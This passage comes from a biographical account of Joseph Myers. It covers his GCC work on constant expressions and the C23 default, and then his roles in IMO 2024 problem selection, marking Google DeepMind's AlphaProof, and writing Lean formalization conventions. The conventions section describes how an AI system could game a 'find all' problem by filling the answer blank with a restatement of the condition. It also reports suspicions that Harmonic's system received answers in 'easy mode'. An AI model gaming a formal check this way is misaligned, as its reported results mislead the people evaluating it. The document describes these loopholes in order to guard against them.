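Myers closed bug 456, *constant expressions constraints* (2009), on 29 March. Three days later, in *Release notes for c-4_5-branch changes* (2009), he warned users that some code might now produce warnings or errors. He also announced an option to make calculations on older Intel-type processors follow C99. The floating-point unit in those processors can keep more digits than the program's number type should have, and C99 specifies when to drop them.

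The first problem was that the compiler crashed when one of the new markers ended up inside another. By 8 April, Myers (2009) was fixing these crashes in *Fix constant expressions ICEs*.

Then a user found that the new compiler could not build the Linux kernel. The kernel had a macro, a reusable piece of code, that checked the size of a type. It gave the size if it was right and otherwise referred to a variable that did not exist, so that the build would fail. The size was right, but the variable was still one of the operands, as in `1 ? 1 : i`, so under the strict rule the result could not be the value of a name in an enumeration.

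On 25 April 2009, Myers relaxed the rule for enumeration values in GCC 4.5, as he had already done for array indexes. GCC now accepts an enumeration value that folds to a whole number, such as `(int)(1.0 + 2.0)`, and reports it only if the user asks for stricter checking with the option `-pedantic`. What GCC accepts by default in these places therefore still depends on folding, although the compiler can now identify and report the expressions that break the rule. GCC 4.5.0 came out on 14 April 2010.

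### C23 and the change of default

GCC supports several versions of C, and programmers can choose one with an option. Many never do, so changing the default can break programs that nobody has edited for years. In October 2014 the developers discussed moving the default from the 1990 version to the 2011 one, and one of them wanted to hear from Myers before going ahead. Myers (2014) approved, but did not think the change should be made "on my say-so alone". The new default took effect in GCC 5 in April 2015.

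In December 2022, Geissler asked for GCC to recognise the name C23 for the next version of the C standard, which the compiler still called C2X (*Support -std=c23/gnu23 as aliases of -std=c2x/gnu2x*, 2022). Myers replied that the standard might not appear in 2023, because the draft still needed a lot of work and the schedule had little room for delay. It was published in 2024, according to GCC's manual.

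GCC's developers made C23 the default that November. As trofi (2024) pointed out in *gcc-15 switched to C23*, this stopped some old programs from compiling. Many programmers had defined their own bool, true and false, but C23 builds these names into the language, so those definitions are now errors. Empty brackets in a declaration such as int f() used to leave open what arguments the function took, and now mean that it takes none. The GCC project had to edit its own tests for both reasons, according to its record of the change. The advice in GCC's porting guide is either to update the code or to select an older version of C. GCC 15.1, the first release with the new default, came out on 25 April 2025.

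The change affected glibc too, because the library provides some functions and definitions only for certain versions of C. In November 2025 another developer argued on GCC's mailing list that new glibc versions were breaking too much software, including the Linux kernel. He proposed that programs that had not explicitly chosen C23 should get only the safer additions to the library. Myers objected that C23 would then behave differently as the compiler's default than when chosen explicitly. He also doubted that the library changes were breaking more than one would expect from changes to the language itself. The other developer conceded that Myers's objection seemed to rule out the existing ways of selecting features, but still wanted programmers to be able to return to an older set of library features without installing a separate copy of glibc.

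## Choosing the IMO 2024 problems, marking an AI's answers and writing problems in Lean

Ukraine was due to host the 2024 IMO, but because of the Russian invasion the UK hosted it instead, in Bath. Myers chaired the Problem Selection Committee, as he had when the UK last hosted, in 2019. The 2019 committee included Gardiner, who had trained him, and Crane, who won gold alongside him in 1995.

### From 229 proposals to six problems

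Countries could submit proposals until 23 April, and the team leaders were to arrive on 11 July, according to IMO 2024's *65th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2024). The committee therefore had eleven weeks to reduce 229 proposals from 63 countries to a shortlist. IMO 2024's *Problems with Solutions* (2024) lists 15 committee members, including Myers.

Part of the job was checking that the problems were new. The committee dropped one quite late because it was too close to something already known, as Myers later mentioned in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread for Lean users started by Wieser (2024).

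The committee also adjusted the wording. Problem 4, a geometry problem from Poland, originally allowed any triangle ABC. The committee added the condition AB < AC < BC. Without it, some of the points could fall in two other orders along a line, and a proof written for one order would need extra care in the others. Problem 6, from Japan, is about functions on the rational numbers. The result is also true for the real numbers, but the committee kept to the rationals because they allow more varied solutions.

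The Jury made the final choice in Bristol, picking problems from Colombia, Indonesia, Australia, Poland, Hong Kong and Japan. Contestants sat the two exams on 16 and 17 July.

### Turbo the snail

Problem 5, from Hong Kong, concerns a snail called Turbo on a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Monsters hide in 2022 of the cells. Turbo doesn't know where they are, but he knows that there is exactly one in every row except the first and last, and at most one in any column. On each attempt he starts anywhere in the first row and moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. If he meets a monster, he goes back to the first row and tries again, remembering what he has found. The monsters don't move. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he can reach the last row.

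The answer is three. Two attempts may not be enough, because the first cell he enters in row 2 may hold that row's monster, which ends his first attempt. On the second attempt, he has to enter row 3 from a cell in row 2 that is in a different column from the first monster. The cell directly below it may hold row 3's monster, so the second attempt can fail too.

With three attempts, Turbo uses the first to walk along row 2 until he finds its monster. Suppose it is not at either end of the row. The rest of that column is safe, because a column has at most one monster, so he only has to reach the cell beneath the monster. He can go down the next column on the left to row 3 and step right, or down the next column on the right and step left. Each route has one cell that might hold a monster, and both cells are in row 3. Since row 3 has only one monster, at least one route works, and he has two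 attempts left to try them.

If the monster is at the end of row 2, say in column 1, he can get round it on one side only. On the second attempt he goes down the board in a staircase, entering row 2 at column 2 and then alternately moving one cell right and one cell down. If nothing stops him, he reaches the last row. Suppose he meets a monster in row 5. The staircase crosses that row at columns 5 and 6, so the monster is in one of those two cells and columns 1 to 4 are safe. On the third attempt he follows the staircase to row 4, column 4, steps down into row 5 and walks left to column 1. The only monster in column 1 is in row 2, so he can go straight down to the last row. The same detour works if he meets the monster in any other row.

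The committee thought that much of the difficulty was in finding the right number, since contestants might spend a long time trying to prove a wrong one. Four of the six British contestants solved the problem completely, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024).

### Marking AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

On 25 July, four days after the closing ceremony, the AI company Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems. Myers and Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who has won an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, marked the solutions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the systems worked.

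AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check every step. It combined a language model with AlphaZero, a method used earlier to learn chess and Go. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry problems. The table compares their marks with those of Sam Griffiths, a British contestant who had the same total and won silver.

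| Problem | Subject | AI system that solved it | AI marks | Griffiths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | None | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | None | 0 | 7 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 28 | 28 |

The cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. Gowers called one of the AI's constructions "very impressive, and well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

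The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People first translated the problems into formal language for them. Contestants had four and a half hours a day, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. During that time, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked in Wieser's thread whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days, since the students would also have solved more with that long. But he was satisfied that AlphaProof had found the answers itself, as well as proving them.

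Myers and Gowers scored the finished solutions. The account of how the systems produced them, and how long they took, comes from Google DeepMind itself. Lean had already checked the reasoning in AlphaProof's solutions, so people had to judge whether the formal statement matched the original problem and whether the answer was a proper one.

In June 2025 another Lean user argued that the result was effectively a gold, because any student who could solve those four problems would have earned at least one mark on the other two. Myers disagreed in a thread that Jiang (2025) had started, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*. He said that although team leaders are good at asking for marks for vaguely relevant work, coordinators are good at refusing them, and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing, especially on Problems 3 and 6.

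AlphaProof's proofs were valid but strange. Its solution to Problem 2 began with a proof by induction on the number 12, in which the first case contained the whole substance of the argument and the remaining step was trivial. One Lean user pointed out that a few useless steps don't make a proof less valid. Two days after the announcement, Myers suggested that the steps might have a use. Language models can give better results when they produce filler text first, because it gives them more computation before they answer. If something similar was happening here, the useless steps might show where the system predicted it would need more time. Myers did not know whether the idea applied to this kind of search.

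### Lean versions of the shortlist

Before the contest, Myers had written Lean statements of every shortlisted problem outside geometry. He had also written full solutions to a few, including the two that became Problems 1 and 6, and he wrote one for Problem 2 during the IMO.

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. Myers followed a short argument from the marking scheme by Ben Green, his teammate in 1994. Let K = ab + 1, which has no factor in common with a or b. By Euler's theorem, there is a number m such that aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1 on division by K. If n is one less than a multiple of m, then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which equals K. So K divides aⁿ + b and, similarly, bⁿ + a. Since the greatest common divisor is the same for all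 large n, K must divide it for all of them. Now let n be a large multiple of m. Then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so K divides b + 1 and, similarly, a + 1. This means ab + 1 is no larger than a + 1 or b + 1, so a and b must both be 1.

The combinatorics problems took longer. In September 2024 Myers shared his statement of Problem 5 with a warning that it might contain mistakes, because he had not yet tested it by writing a solution. He finished the solution in November and found no mistakes in the statement. That solution was longer than any IMO solution then in mathlib's archive or in Compfiles, another Lean collection, and his December solution to Problem 3 was longer still.

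He had to keep the other statements private until the 2025 contest was over. He released them on 22 July 2025 in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (Myers, 2025). He warned that they leave out the problems the Jury chose, as well as geometry, for which mathlib had lacked too many definitions. He also warned that nobody had checked the statements carefully and that they do not follow the conventions he had since worked out. By then he had added enough geometry to mathlib to state three more of the shortlisted problems cleanly, including Problem 4.

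### Conventions for stating a problem

The same problem can be stated in Lean in many ways, and some may be easier for an AI system than others. In November 2022, Myers (2022) asked for detailed conventions and independent review of the statements in the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win IMO gold. He proposed his own conventions in January 2025 in *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025).

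One of Myers's complaints was that Google DeepMind had put each IMO 2024 problem into a single theorem, with no separate definitions. He thought this was why its staff did not have a Lean version of Problem 5 ready on the day they received the paper. He said the problem is quite straightforward to state with separate definitions for things like the board and Turbo's path.

In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers says that the formal version of a problem should require everything the original required and give nothing away. This takes care because Lean gives values to some expressions that have none in ordinary mathematics. For example, it treats 1/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. The function in Problem 5 of 1994, on which Myers lost a mark as a contestant, is defined only for numbers greater than −1. His conventions also keep that restriction, so that the formal function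 has no values elsewhere.

He also works from the English papers that contestants received, because later copies can be wrong. One problem from 1971 asks for a proof that a certain kind of non-empty finite set exists. The copy on the IMO's official website omitted the word "non-empty", which made the problem trivial, since the empty set satisfies the other conditions. In September 2025 Myers confirmed the original wording with a scan of the paper from the UK IMO Register.

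"Find all" problems raise a further difficulty. Myers's example is to find every natural number n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. His Lean file has two blanks, one for the answer and one for a proof that the answer equals the set of all such n. A proper answer is {1, 2}, and a solver would need Fermat's Last Theorem to prove it.

But a system could fill in the first blank with "the set of all n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive integers". It would then only have to prove that this set equals itself, which takes one word in Lean, and Lean would accept the proof because the statement is true. A rule that allowed only short lists of numbers would catch this case, but other problems have answers that are functions or infinite sets, and there is no general test for whether such an answer solves the problem or only restates it. Myers therefore wants a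 person to inspect the answer. Compfiles has a checking program that prints the answer so that someone can do this.

Myers rejects putting the correct answer into the statement and asking only for the proof, because contestants have to find the answer themselves. Lean users call this simpler approach "easy mode".

Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind, who called the conventions a great resource, suggested a different layout. The file would define Question(A) to mean "A is the set of all such n", and the solver would supply some A and prove Question(A). The file would then have no blanks, and people could prove two versions of a problem equivalent without first choosing an answer. Myers replied that this would move the conditions of many problems away from their usual place in a Lean theorem. Two versions might also expect different types of answer, he said, and proving them equivalent would then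 require a way to convert between the types. He kept his own layout. With either layout, Lean would accept an answer that just copies the problem's condition, so someone has to read the answer.

Myers did take another of Wieser's suggestions. He had planned for each file to load only the parts of mathlib it needed, but Wieser warned that such files break easily when mathlib changes or a solver loads more of it. By the end of January the conventions required every file to load the whole library.

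### AI at the IMO in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Myers wrote that formal proofs should be the standard for judging AI systems. Language models at the time often guessed the right answer and backed it with plausible but fatally flawed reasoning. He thought that good solutions in ordinary language would be of some interest, but that nobody could be expected to check a ten-thousand-page proof by hand.

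On 28 June, about two weeks before the 2025 contest in Australia, he set out in Jiang's thread how to mark AI solutions written in ordinary language. He said the coordinators who had marked the contestants' work on a problem should also mark the AI's, using the same confidential marking scheme. If a system made many attempts, it should select which to submit without help from its developers. He also warned that companies might rush out their results while the people best able to comment were still at the IMO or travelling home.

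On 16 July, Myers (2025) published unofficial Lean versions of that year's problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements*. He wrote that companies did not have to use his versions, but that any that reported results in Lean without agreeing on a common version would deserve criticism for avoiding comparison.

The two best-known results did not use Lean. OpenAI announced on 19 July that a language model had scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked from the official wording in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later (Thaman, 2025, *gdm claims gold medal*). Both systems solved every problem except the sixth. Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that those five problems were no harder than ones AI could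 already solve.

The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused an argument. A problem-setter and marker at the contest complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that one company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Myers wrote about the timing twice on 19 July. In his first post, he stressed that he could not speak for the IMO or its Board, but reported a conversation at the closing party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General. She was happy for him to say that the Jury and coordinators generally found it "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the contest. He added that the coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. He did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had marked OpenAI's solutions.

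Two hours later he gave his own, harsher opinion. He saw the announcement as typical of AI companies that felt entitled to take whatever they could get, including text for training, without regard for its owners. He also wrote that programs collecting data for AI had apparently overloaded the IMO's system for entering marks, so the organisers had taken down the public scoreboard.

Willison collected the companies' replies on his blog. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a member of the IMO Board had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it did. This is compatible with Myers's report, since the ceremony came before the party, but the coordinators had wanted a much longer wait. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company held back its result because the Board had asked all the laboratories to wait until the results were independently verified and the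 students had received the recognition they deserved.

The companies also had their solutions marked in different ways. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's. According to Jiang (2025), in *openai claiming gold medal results*, OpenAI said it had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest about two months earlier and had never been invited to an ordinary-language version. Hassabis said that IMO coordinators had officially graded Google DeepMind's solutions. One coordinator, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, was sceptical of any such claim, having seen company representatives at the closing party asking coordinators to mark solutions on their laptops. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's President, said that a correct proof was valid whoever produced it, but that the IMO could not confirm how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped.

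The question of easy mode came up again on 28 July, when the company Harmonic presented solutions in Lean. In *Harmonic*, a thread started by Meiburg (2025), Myers asked whether Harmonic's system had received the answers along with the problems, as the company's video seemed to show.

In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored full marks on that year's IMO, as the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.
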